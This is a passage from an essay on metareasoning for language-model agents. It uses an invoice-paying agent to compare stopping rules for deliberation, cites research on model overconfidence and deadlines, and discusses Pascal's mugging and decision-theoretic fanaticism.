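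A limit of $300 is also very high for a language model. At an assumed price of $10 per million reasoning tokens, it would allow 30 million tokens for one invoice. The limit shows that the value of thinking about enormous stakes is not enormous. Separately, thinking about a speculative hypothesis is unlikely to produce an answer, which brings that value close to zero.

An agent may also need to compare another step of thinking with what the same computation could contribute later, rather than with the tokens or dollars it uses. Hay and colleagues modified a program that played Go on a small board so that it stopped simulating moves once another simulation seemed to be worth less than a set threshold. It saved the unused simulations for later moves, so running one now meant giving up whatever it could have contributed later in the game. The modified program won up to 64% of its games against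 a version using a standard search method. An invoice agent with a fixed monthly budget is in a similar position, since tokens used on simulated suppliers are not available for the next suspicious account number.

### Steps that pay off only together

Calculating the true value of a computation means considering every sequence of thoughts that might follow it, which is usually impossible. Russell and Wefald's shortcut was to treat each step as if it were the last. The resulting estimate is called myopic:

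VOC₁(c, b) = E[U(b′)] − cost(c) − U(b)

The only change from the full formula is that U(b′), the value of acting immediately after the step, replaces V(b′), the value of continuing in the best way.

The myopic estimate can go badly wrong when a step is useful only in combination with a later one. Suppose the $5 account check has two parts: $3 to retrieve last year's invoice from an archive and $2 to compare the numbers. Retrieving the invoice reveals nothing about fraud until the agent makes the comparison, so its myopic value is −$3. An agent relying on that estimate would stop there and never complete a check worth about $170. Callaway and colleagues describe an official deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may not be enough to show that a city is safe, but two or more could be.

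In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald themselves called the single-step assumption "untenable in general", although their program still soundly beat a standard search at Othello. Hay and colleagues showed that whenever the myopic, single-step estimate favours another computation, the best policy also continues, but the myopic policy may stop when the best policy would not. In their simulations with 25 options, the myopic policy soon reached a point where no single computation could change the final choice, and from there even a very small penalty for each computation didn't help it. An agent can therefore rely on a myopic estimate that favours continuing, but one that favours stopping is a weak reason to stop unless it would also favour stopping after every result that further thought could produce.

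Several later methods look further ahead. Hay and colleagues proposed a "blinkered" policy, which considers any number of future computations but only about one option at a time. The policy is much easier to calculate than the full solution and clearly outperformed the other policies in the same simulations, but it works only when each computation concerns a single option.

Callaway and colleagues instead used the fact that the benefit of a computation, before subtracting any penalty for doing it, lies between its myopic value and the value of perfect information. Their program learns from practice how much weight to give each. They tested it on a task in which an agent predicts one of two outcomes and can first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, with a penalty for each. It did on average 20.3% better than the myopic policy and never fell more than about 5% short of the optimum. An exact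 analysis of the same task found that the myopic estimate was perfectly accurate when the penalty was highest, but that the value of perfect information needed more weight than the myopic value when the penalty was low. Reasoning tokens cost little compared with what is at stake in most decisions, so myopic estimates are likely to mislead language-model agents.

This method has a problem with speculative hypotheses, however. The value of perfect information can be large even if no computation could provide any of it. With both worries open, knowing that the exotic one is false would be worth $100, so a program that gives this figure a fixed weight would keep running computations that can't provide the answer. The method's function for specifying which unknowns each computation can tell the agent about could help. A designer could use it to record that comparing account numbers is informative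 about fraud and that imagining chains of events is not informative about catastrophe, but the designer would have to make that judgement correctly.

Sezener and Dayan look ahead differently, valuing an action partly for the thinking it allows later. They imagine two rooms, one with two closed boxes and the other with five, and a person who may choose only one box. Suppose each box is equally likely to hold $100 or nothing. If the person must choose blindly, both rooms are worth $50. If the person can look inside the boxes after entering a room, the two-box room is worth $75 and the five-box room about $97. The value of choosing blindly is a lower limit and the value with complete knowledge is an upper limit, and any realistic amount of looking gives a value between them. Holding an invoice is like choosing the larger room, because someone can still examine it tomorrow, whereas a payment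 may be impossible to reverse.

Looking further ahead itself takes computation. Sezener notes that choosing computations perfectly is harder than making the original decision, so an agent that already reasons well may do better with no metareasoning than with perfect metareasoning. Some metareasoning that takes little computation can still be better than either.

Language models show a similar pattern to the two-part account check. In *VERS* (2026), a model worked on questions until it had given the same answer at four successive checks, typically after about 540 tokens. Returning that answer immediately was 13.7 percentage points less accurate than letting the model continue normally, even though another paragraph of thinking would have seemed worthless at that point. Most of the difference came from writing out the final response, since a model that stopped thinking but still wrote a full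 response was 3.9 points less accurate than one that continued. An answer that has stopped changing can therefore still benefit from more computation.

### What agents know about their own prospects

These calculations require an agent to know how likely a step is to change its decision and how much better the new decision would be. Russell's Othello program took these figures from statistics on earlier positions. A language model facing an unfamiliar task usually has only its own judgement to rely on. Researchers have mostly tested whether models can predict their own success, which is a related but simpler ability.

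In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. Other copies of the same models estimated the chance of success during the work and after seeing the finished code.

| Model | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three-quarters of the way through | Estimate after seeing the result | Actual success |
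|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Confidence fell during the work by almost the same amount in attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed, so the fall was little use as a warning. Asking the models to look for bugs made their estimates more accurate, but GPT-5.2-Codex lowered all its estimates by about the same amount and got no better at telling good code from bad. An agent can therefore become more doubtful as it thinks without having learned anything, which is also a danger with speculative hypotheses.

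Newer and smaller models show the same overconfidence. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to predict their success on tasks in a computer terminal. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points on two sets of tasks, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. One of the small models gave itself an 88% chance of completing a task that it failed in all 32 attempts. The paper concluded that the small models' estimates were too unreliable for deciding how much computation to use.

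Poor estimates matter because models appear to act on them. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*) offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that a model could complete half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, became more selective after failures and earned more, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. This suggests that giving an agent better estimates would help more than teaching it the formulas.

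Training can make an agent's confidence estimates more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for giving accurate confidence estimates at each step of simulated household tasks. The average gap between its estimates and its actual success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From the first step, the estimates indicated which tasks the model was likely to fail. They were less reliable for judging whether a particular attempt at a task was going well, which is closer to the information an agent needs when deciding whether to continue.

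Even a perfect forecast of success would not show whether to keep thinking. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, give the example of two chains of reasoning that both have a 50% chance of ending in a correct answer. In one, the answer available now has a 75% chance of being correct, so the model should stop. In the other, it has a 25% chance, so the model should continue. The value of continuing is

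Φ − π − λK

where Φ is the probability that the final answer will be correct, π is the probability that the current answer is correct, K is the expected amount of further computation, and λ is the price of a unit of computation. A forecast of success supplies only Φ.

Zhou and colleagues measured both probabilities on mathematics problems. At 379 points where a small model already had the correct answer, continuing reduced its accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, and a few problems accounted for most of the loss. They also inserted a false remark into the reasoning, which said the model had made an error and suggested a wrong answer. The model was then correct 32.2% of the time if it had to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time if it could continue, almost as often as without the remark. A model that has just read a misleading claim may need more thought to recover from it, so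 a limit on deliberation should not force an agent to act immediately after reading something alarming.

Designers who estimate the value of further thinking from past records can underestimate it. Easy problems finish early, leaving the hard ones, so accuracy often falls as reasoning gets longer even when the extra reasoning helps. When Zhou and colleagues followed the same chains of reasoning over time, the chains' answers improved. For one model, accuracy among unfinished chains was 8.3 points lower at 4,096 tokens than at 2,048, but the chains still unfinished at 4,096 tokens had gained 8.5 points over that interval.

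There is some evidence that stronger models are better at judging where thinking is useful, even if they can't state their chances of success accurately. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive visual puzzles. The stronger models spent a larger share of their thinking on the hard puzzles, though they didn't think more overall. The weaker ones thought almost as long about the easy puzzles as the hard ones.

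Rough figures are often good enough for ordinary worries. The $5 account check is assumed to catch 90% of hijacks, but it pays for itself if it catches more than about 2.6%. If it does catch 90%, it pays for itself as long as the chance of a hijack is above about 0.06%, so it would still be worthwhile if the agent's 2% estimate were thirty times too high. The exotic worry has no similar margin, because nobody has data on how often thinking about such worries correctly changes a decision.

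If the agent decides to pay, the $300 ceiling also depends on how accurate its probabilities are. If it believes that fraud is very unlikely but half of its invoices are fraudulent, paying without a check costs $5,000 on average, and perfect information would have saved $4,850. If it holds the invoice instead, it can lose no more than $300 compared with the best choice, however wrong its estimate is. Stopping deliberation early is therefore much safer if the agent then holds the invoice than if it pays.

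## Choosing a rule for when to stop

An agent rarely has the numbers it needs to calculate what another step of thinking is worth, so designers use simpler stopping rules. These rules differ mainly in how much the agent has to know to use them.

| Rule | The agent stops when | It needs to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | it has used a set number of tokens or seconds | nothing about the particular task | hard cases get cut off |
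| Good-enough level | an option meets a set standard | what standard to use | anything outside the standard gets ignored |
| Monitoring | recent progress no longer justifies continuing | how good its current answer is, and how such answers usually improve | some questions show no measurable progress |
| Marginal rule | another hour would cost more than it gains | how fast thinking improves the decision | small errors about learning can change the answer enormously |
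| Reservation values | its best find beats the score of everything unexplored | the prize, probability and cost of each possibility | an exaggerated prize goes to the front of the queue |

### Fixed budgets and deadlines

A fixed budget takes almost no computation to apply. If software outside the model enforces it, the agent can't exceed it, however large the stakes a message describes. But the designer has to set the budget before seeing the tasks, so it will be too large for some and too small for others. This does more harm if the longest deliberations are also the most useful.

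*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) measured this with simulated laboratory decisions. A model received a few noisy measurements of a sample and had to accept or reject it. Accepting a good sample earned one point, accepting a bad one lost a point, and rejecting earned nothing, apart from a negligible deduction for handling. If the answer came late, the software rejected the sample as a safe default. The simulation was simple enough for the researchers to calculate the best decision exactly.

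In one comparison with 60 seconds allowed, Claude Haiku 5.5 earned 0.123 points more per decision when it thought first than when it answered directly. With 2.1 seconds allowed, it earned only 0.005 points more.

The researchers collected answers to 1,200 new decisions under a 60-second limit, then worked out which would have met a 2.1-second limit. When the model was allowed to think, about 45% of its answers would have arrived in time. These were worth 0.05 points more than rejecting the sample, while the late answers were worth 0.25 points more. The shorter limit would therefore have discarded most of the benefit of allowing the model to think. In 96% of the on-time answers, the model had chosen to use no thinking tokens.

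A designer who measures speed and quality separately will overestimate the value of thinking if late answers gain more than on-time ones. Suppose half of a model's answers arrive in time and the average answer gains 0.2 points. The expected gain would seem to be 0.1 points per decision. But if on-time answers gain 0.05 and late ones 0.35, the real gain is 0.025. In the experiment, multiplying the on-time rate by the average gain predicted 0.047 points per decision, but the actual gain was 0.023. The overestimate appeared again in 300 further decisions, although the two runs gave different results on whether thinking or answering directly was better at 2.1 seconds. The experiment also didn't establish how much of the late answers' value came from the extra thinking and how much from harder cases having more to gain.

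A time limit also allows less thought when the server is busy. Barazandeh and colleagues ran a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a single processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The share of thinking-mode answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%, even though the server's total output tripled. At the average speeds they observed, 45 seconds was enough for about 1,500 tokens under the light load and 600 under the heavy one. A designer who tests a time limit on a quiet server may therefore find that the agent hardly ever finishes thinking in real use.

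The researchers detected no improvement in Haiku's decisions when it thought at medium or high effort rather than low. But some thinking did help it to stop. In a version of the task that let the model ask for more measurements, it often asked for one when no time was left to take it. Without thinking, these requests accounted for 0.189 of the 0.268 points that it lost per decision compared with the best choice. With thinking, it lost only 0.043 points per decision to them. An agent that doesn't deliberate at all may fail to notice that it is time to act.

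Software can soften a deadline by requesting a quick answer and a thinking answer together. It uses the thinking answer if that arrives in time, the quick one if it doesn't, and the safe default if neither does. In a replay of recorded answers, this earned slightly more than the better single method at each deadline, but it cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone. A live trial was inconclusive. The default also has to be safe. When the researchers rescored their answers as if the software accepted the sample whenever an answer was late, late answers reduced earnings far more.

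### Good-enough levels

Under Simon's satisficing rule, an agent stops searching when it finds an option that is good enough, regardless of how long it has looked. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) gives the example of a traveller who wants a three-star hotel room for under $150, with breakfast, within five miles of a conference. The traveller considers hotels one at a time and books the first one that meets every condition.

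This requires no probabilities, but it leaves out a lot. The traveller treats a $149 room and a $1 room as equally good and ignores a rewards programme that isn't on the list. The traveller also rejects an excellent $100 room six miles away, and may pay nearly $150 for one that is barely satisfactory.

The invoice agent may miss any real danger that the list of conditions leaves out. But if the list requires proof that the payment could not cause a disaster, no payment will qualify. An agent without a fallback would then keep searching forever.

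### Monitoring progress

Some procedures can be interrupted at any point and still give a usable result. *Anytime Problem Solving Using Dynamic Programming* defines an anytime algorithm as one that returns some answer for any allocation of time. For example, a route planner can start with a rough route and keep shortening it. An agent using such a procedure can check its progress as it works and decide each time whether to continue.

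Suppose an agent is reconciling a supplier's account. The answer it has now is worth $60, and a complete one would be worth $100. Each round of work costs $10 and has an even chance of completing the answer. If the agent must fix the number of rounds in advance, its best choice is one or two, either of which leaves it with $70 on average after costs. If it can check after each round and stop once the answer is complete, it needs two rounds on average and ends up with an average of $80. If checking is free, monitoring is therefore worth $10. If each check costs more than $5, the agent does better with a fixed number of rounds.

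Hansen and Zilberstein (1996) developed a general method for monitoring anytime algorithms. It accounts for the cost of checking, how much the algorithm's progress varies, how the value of an answer changes with time, and how well the monitor can judge the current answer. Such methods need a performance profile, a record of how answers to similar problems have improved over time. *Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines* (Hansen and Cohen, 1992) showed that a program working to a deadline can calculate the best monitoring rule from a model of the task's costs, duration and payoff, or learn the same rule from experience without a model.

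Monitoring fails when the profile doesn't fit the problem. If a missing document makes the supplier's account impossible to complete, an agent that still assumes even odds of success will keep spending $10 a round. It should lower its estimate after each failure, but that requires some idea of how often accounts can't be completed.

It is harder to choose a stopping rule for speculative hypotheses, because the agent has neither a profile nor a way to judge its current answer. Its own confidence is a poor substitute, since confidence can fall just as much when the work is succeeding as when it is failing, as happened in the coding experiments described earlier.

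A language model may return nothing if it hits its token cap while reasoning, so it isn't automatically an anytime algorithm, which has a usable answer ready whenever it is interrupted. A designer can bring it closer by having the agent record a provisional action at the start, such as holding an invoice, and replace it only when it finds good reason to. If the agent is interrupted before then, the invoice stays on hold.

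### When another hour costs more than it gains

The marginal rule is to continue as long as the next bit of thinking gains more than it costs. Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. The right one wins M dollars, the wrong one loses M dollars, and thinking costs $100 an hour. If q(t) is the chance of choosing correctly after t hours, the expected payoff is

(2q(t) − 1)M − 100t

Suppose also that q(t) = 1 − 0.5e^(−t). The agent starts with a 50% chance of being right, which rises to 82% after one hour and 93% after two. The payoff becomes M(1 − e^(−t)) − 100t. After t hours, further thinking adds Me^(−t) dollars an hour before costs. The agent should stop when this rate falls to the $100 hourly cost, at t = ln(M/100). This takes 4.6 hours for stakes of $10,000 and only 23 hours for stakes of a trillion dollars.

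The result is very different if learning slows down in another way. With q(t) = 1 − 0.5/(1 + t), the best stopping time is √(M/100) − 1.

| Chance of being right after t hours | Best time for $10,000 | Best time for $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − 0.5e^(−t) | 4.6 hours | 23 hours |
| 1 − 0.5/(1 + t) | 9 hours | about 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| 50%, however long the agent thinks | 0 | 0 |

If thinking teaches the agent nothing, it should act immediately whatever the stakes.

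The rate of learning matters as much as the stakes. On the first curve, raising the stakes from $10,000 to $1 trillion, a factor of 100 million, increases the best time from 4.6 hours to 23. Making the agent learn ten times more slowly, with the stakes still at $10,000, has the same effect. If it learns a hundred times more slowly, the best time drops to zero, because even the first hour isn't worth $100.

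An agent can't easily tell which curve it is on, because after fifteen minutes its chance of being right is 61% on the first curve and 60% on the second. But with a trillion dollars at stake, it should stop within a day if it is on one curve and think for eleven years if it is on the other.

An agent can rarely be certain that more thinking will teach it nothing. Suppose it believes that unlimited thought could raise its chance of being right from 50% to 50.00005%, at the same pace as on the first curve. With a trillion dollars at stake, it should still think for more than nine hours. An agent that has learned to distrust tiny probabilities of disaster can therefore still be kept deliberating by a tiny probability that more thinking will help.

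A safe default solves this. The bet above has none, since the agent must risk M whichever action it picks. The invoice agent can hold the payment, which limits the value of any answer to $300. If deliberation costs $100 an hour, it is worth at most three hours.

The cost of delay can also rise with the stakes. Suppose that instead of costing $100 an hour, waiting reduces whatever the agent stands to win or lose by 1% an hour. M then multiplies the whole payoff and doesn't affect the best stopping time, which on the first curve is about 4.6 hours whether the stakes are ten thousand dollars or a trillion. Someone who argues that a decision is too important to rush assumes that the loss from delay doesn't grow with the importance of the decision.

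### Which possibility to examine first

So far the agent has had one question to think about, but in practice it has several and must choose what order to take them in. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, by the economist Martin Weitzman (1979), solves a version of this that he called Pandora's problem. Pandora has several closed boxes, each with an uncertain prize and a fee for opening it. She can open as many as she likes, in any order, but keeps only the best prize she finds.

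Weitzman's solution gives each box a score, called its reservation value. Suppose a box contains a prize V with probability p and is otherwise empty, and opening it costs c. If Pandora already has a prize worth z, opening the box leaves her with pV + (1 − p)z − c on average. This is more than z only if z is less than

V − c/p

This expression is the box's reservation value. Pandora should open the boxes in descending order of reservation value and stop when the best prize she has found is worth more than the reservation value of every closed box.

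A box's expected value is a poor guide to this order. In Weitzman's main example, a company can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 55 or 100, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 but otherwise nothing. After allowing for interest, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet the company should try omega first, which yields 56.3 on average, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. The company can still develop alpha if omega fails, and avoids the cost of alpha if omega succeeds. Weitzman concluded that unlikely but very valuable possibilities are good candidates for early investigation.

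This is sensible advice for a research department but risky for an agent with a vivid imagination:

| Box | Prize V | Probability p | Cost c | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $100 | 0.5 | $5 | $90 |
| Exotic | $1 billion | 1 in a million | $5 | $995 million |

The agent should open the exotic box first. If the figures are right, this is a sound choice, because a $5 fee buys an average return of $1,000 and the ordinary box will still be there afterwards. But the rule depends on accurate inputs. If the true probability is below five in a billion, the exotic box isn't worth opening. At 5.1 in a billion, its reservation value is about $20 million, far above the ordinary box's. The agent would have to tell these probabilities apart to know whether to open the exotic box first or leave it closed.

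An agent that invents hypotheses can keep adding exotic boxes without end. With a million of them, it could spend $5 million before opening the ordinary one. In Weitzman's model, the contents of each box are independent of the others, so Pandora learns nothing about the next box from those she has opened, whereas a person would become suspicious after a few thousand empty ones. Weitzman listed this kind of learning among the features his model leaves out, and he warned that the rule depends on its assumptions more than one might expect.

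Two other assumptions fit the invoice agent badly. The first is that opening a box always reveals what is inside, whereas thinking about a speculative hypothesis usually takes effort without settling it. The relevant probability is therefore the chance that investigation will produce the prize, which may be far lower than the chance that the hypothesis is true. The second is that Pandora can't take a box without opening it, whereas the invoice agent can hold a payment without investigating anything. Laura Doval, another economist, notes that this second assumption keeps the rule simple but restricts its use.

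Weitzman's rule is more useful when the possible prizes are equal, as when several checks could each find the cause of the same accounting error. The agent should then start with the check that has the highest probability of success per dollar. The size of the prize doesn't affect the order, so a 30% chance for $2 comes before a 50% chance for $5 whether the error involves a hundred dollars or a million.

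When the boxes are identical, the rule reduces to satisficing. Pandora opens boxes until she finds a prize above their shared reservation value, which gives a principled way to set the threshold for "good enough". But an agent needs reliable probabilities to calculate that threshold, and designers often choose satisficing because they don't have reliable probabilities.

### Deciding how long to decide

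Choosing among these rules, or adjusting one to the task, also takes thought. In 1971 I. J. Good described an ideal of rationality in which the agent maximises expected utility after allowing for the time and effort of deliberation. Savage had already suspected that any such allowance would lead to a paradox but could not prove it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The difficulty is that an agent deciding how to decide can then ask how to make that decision, and so on without end.

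In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) describes an agent that can take either $100 or a mystery payment, which is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent could test the number, but may not know how long the test will take or which method is best. It could buy a book about methods, but might be unsure whether the book is worth buying. If the agent is too limited to pick the best action, there is no obvious reason to assume it can pick the best way of choosing one.

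Lipman's answer starts with the list of possible actions, then adds every way of thinking about which action to take, every way of thinking about how to think about that, and so on. He proved that if this process goes on long enough, beyond every finite number of steps, it reaches a list to which it can add nothing new. That list contains everything the agent could do, including all its ways of thinking, and the agent chooses whatever looks best to it. We can therefore assume without contradiction that a limited agent uses the procedure it believes to be best.

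This helps an economist who wants a consistent model more than an engineer who wants a working agent. Lipman stresses that the modeller, not the agent, considers the infinite sequence. The agent's perceptions can also be completely wrong, so the procedure that looks best to it may be a bad one. Thorstad objects that limited agents don't face a problem nearly that elaborate, because each extra level takes more thought and soon adds little.

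People do stop deliberating somewhere. Hanti Lin's *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) takes the philosophical problem to be explaining why it is rational to stop there. The philosopher Jon Elster's solution was to decide at some level to stop deliberating and act on what is good enough (satisficing). Thorstad replies that this assumes what Elster needed to prove. Satisficing requires a standard, an order of search and a way to adjust the standard, and the agent could deliberate about all of these too.

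Thorstad would instead judge each level separately. An action is rational if it has the highest expected value of those available, and a way of deliberating is rational if it has the highest expected value after accounting for the time and effort it takes. At high levels, the best option will usually be not to think at all. On this view, a good stopping rule can lead to a bad action. If the invoice agent follows its rule for when to stop and pays a fraudster, the payment was still a mistake, but one mistake doesn't show that the rule was wrong. A designer has to judge the rule by its results over many invoices.

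### Why the top level should be simple

Even without the regress, finding the best way to allocate thought can take an impractical amount of computation. Conitzer and Sandholm proved in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that three basic metareasoning tasks are computationally hard.

An agent may have to divide a fixed amount of thinking time among several problems. For example, a newspaper company might have to plan delivery routes in three cities overnight. With five hours of computing time, its best plan is to spend three hours on one city and two on another, which saves 2.5 units of cost. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third city, which saves 4. An extra hour can therefore change the whole plan. Finding the best division of time is NP-complete in general, even if the company can predict perfectly what each hour will achieve. No known method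 solves such problems in time that grows only as a polynomial in their size.

The proof of this result does not rule out methods that work quickly when the numbers involved are small. The problem also becomes easy if each additional hour spent on a task always brings less improvement than the one before. But Conitzer and Sandholm point out that many algorithms have a set-up phase in which nothing improves, and some make new progress after they seem to have stalled.

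They also studied an agent that must choose one of several options and has limited time to test them. This problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, even when each option can be tested only once and can turn out to be worth only −1, 0 or 1. The simplest cases closely resemble Pandora's boxes, except that the agent has a hard limit on its total effort instead of losing some of its reward with each test. With that change, Weitzman's simple solution no longer works. Choosing tests to determine the state of the world can be even harder.

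These results cover the worst cases, and an agent can often do well with an approximation. But they show that a designer shouldn't expect the agent to calculate the ideal amount of thought before every decision. Designers usually put a fixed rule that takes little computation at the top level and don't let the agent deliberate about it. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* notes that several planning programs already use rules of thumb to control their reasoning.

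Stuart Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, gives a theoretical reason for the designer to choose the stopping rule. A machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must perform best in the environments the machine is meant for. Russell calls this program bounded optimal and argues that designers should aim for it. The machine then runs the program without having to compare it with others. The argument guarantees that a best program exists, but finding it may be very difficult.

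A designer can justify much more thought than the agent can, because one choice of rule applies to every invoice. If planning its deliberation in detail would save the agent $2 per invoice but cost $3 in computation, the agent shouldn't do it. But if a designer could get the same $2 saving by spending $5,000 to study past invoices and improve the fixed rule, the study would pay for itself in two and a half months at 1,000 invoices a month. Past invoices can show how often account checks catch fraud and how long they take, but the designer has to choose a limit for the exotic worry without any such records.

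## Setting a cut-off for tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

An agent that stops thinking about a possibility still has to decide how much weight to give it. If the invoice agent stops thinking about the exotic worry but keeps its raw estimate, the extra $1,000 of expected loss still makes it hold every invoice. The company saves some reasoning tokens but still pays the late fees.

A designer therefore needs a second rule, for how unsettled possibilities affect the agent's choice. The simplest is a discount threshold, a probability below which the agent treats a possibility as having probability zero. Philosophers have examined this rule and several alternatives, and each leads to bad decisions in some cases.

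### Two muggings

The problem began as a puzzle about AI. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a compact notation for huge numbers. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

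Yudkowsky was thinking of an AI that follows a formal version of Occam's razor, in which a hypothesis becomes less probable as the shortest program describing it gets longer. Adding an arrow makes the program only slightly longer but raises the stakes enormously, so the stakes grow much faster than the probability shrinks, and the threat dominates the AI's calculation. A person would laugh at the stranger, but an AI that simply runs this calculation would pay. Yudkowsky had no solution, and wrote that he would rather doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over the money.

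In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) retold the story as a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet's contents are worth one happy day to him, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days against the one he gives up, and Pascal hands over the wallet. The mugger asks for the probability before he chooses what to promise. He can therefore always find an offer large enough to persuade an agent that will state a nonzero probability for any claim and puts no limit on how much an outcome can matter.

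One might reply that larger promises are less believable. Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger perhaps one chance in 1,000 of returning with 100 livres, but a much lower chance of returning with 20,000, since the mugger probably doesn't have that much. The philosopher Peter Baumann suggested that credibility should likewise fall as the promised happiness rises. A 2010 forum post, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, objects that the doubt is mainly about whether the mugger has magic at all. If he does, he may be able to keep a bigger promise just as easily.

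In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger relies on academic work instead of magic, giving Pascal extracts on how many people could live in the future if humanity survives. An agent that rejected only outlandish claims would have no reason to reject these.

### A series of good trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is so hard to find a satisfactory rule. In its example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering new swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by another 0.1%.

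| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks excellent, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking gambles must have one of three unattractive features:

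- A reckless theory ranks an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough finite gain above any sure gain, however good.
- A timid theory sometimes ranks a gamble no higher after an arbitrarily large increase in its prize, if the chance of winning has fallen even slightly.
- A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

The proof uses a series of trades like the devil's. If a theory isn't timid, some increase in the prize always makes up for a slight drop in probability, so each trade in a suitable series is an improvement. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, which makes the theory reckless. Recklessness is almost the same as fanaticism, the view that some tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any modest good for certain.

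The same choice arises with losses. An agent is reckless about losses if it would accept any certain loss to avoid a tiny chance of a terrible enough disaster. The invoice agent that holds every payment is becoming reckless in this way.

### Arguments for accepting fanaticism

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that we should accept the reckless option. In its example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund speculative physics with a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful future lives possible. Wilkinson admits that choosing the physics feels wrong, but he doesn't trust the feeling, because people's intuitions are unreliable even for much larger probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million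 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss, as if the chance were zero.

He also argues that rejecting fanaticism has stranger consequences than accepting it. Suppose someone thinks that saving 100 lives for certain is at least as good as a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number. They might still think that a one-in-a-million chance of saving enough people is better than saving one life for certain. In that case, their ranking can change when the number of lives on each side is multiplied by 100, even though the odds stay the same. If they instead think that no such gamble is better than a sure benefit, however small, there must be two almost identical probabilities such that no benefit at the lower one, however enormous, is better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

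Wilkinson's favourite argument concerns the Indus Valley, an ancient civilisation that archaeologists know fairly little about. Suppose a person judges actions by the total good in all of history. Wilkinson shows that if this person is uncertain enough about how good life was in the Indus Valley, a long shot that they would otherwise reject can become the better choice. This follows from stochastic dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Yet the person may also know that they would reject the long shot again after learning the truth about the Indus Valley, whatever it was, and still be unable to reject it without doing years of research.

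The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell replies in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) that fanatics have the same problem. Fanaticism implies that some gambles are better than all of their possible results, because they always include a chance of something better. If X and Y are two such gambles with separate random draws, and Y's prizes are slightly better, then Y is the better gamble. But before X is drawn, any result of Y is worse than X. So a fanatic who prefers Y knows that they would no longer prefer it after learning its result.

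Jeffrey Russell finds a similar problem with an argument of Beckstead and Thomas, who object that on a timid theory the best choice can depend on events in distant galaxies that nobody can affect. Suppose lottery W creates two happy lives with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8 and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same odds but create one life fewer in each case, so W is better than either. If distant events never affect which choice is best, W here and another W in a distant galaxy must together be better than X here and Y there. But a coin can link the lotteries so that on heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W, and on tails, X and Y swap roles. X and Y together then always create as many lives as two copies of W. If the number of happy lives is all that matters, distant events must therefore affect some choices.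 Russell concludes that the general principles behind both arguments count against fanaticism, while restricted versions of them support it, and he doesn't claim to know which side is right.

Fanaticism also makes it hard to stop investigating. Beckstead and Thomas describe a future society that is almost sure nobody can ever create infinite value. It can either build an excellent finite utopia or keep looking for a way to create infinite value. A reckless society would probably devote nearly everything to the search. It would grow ever more certain that the search would fail, but would continue because it could never be completely certain.

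### A middle position

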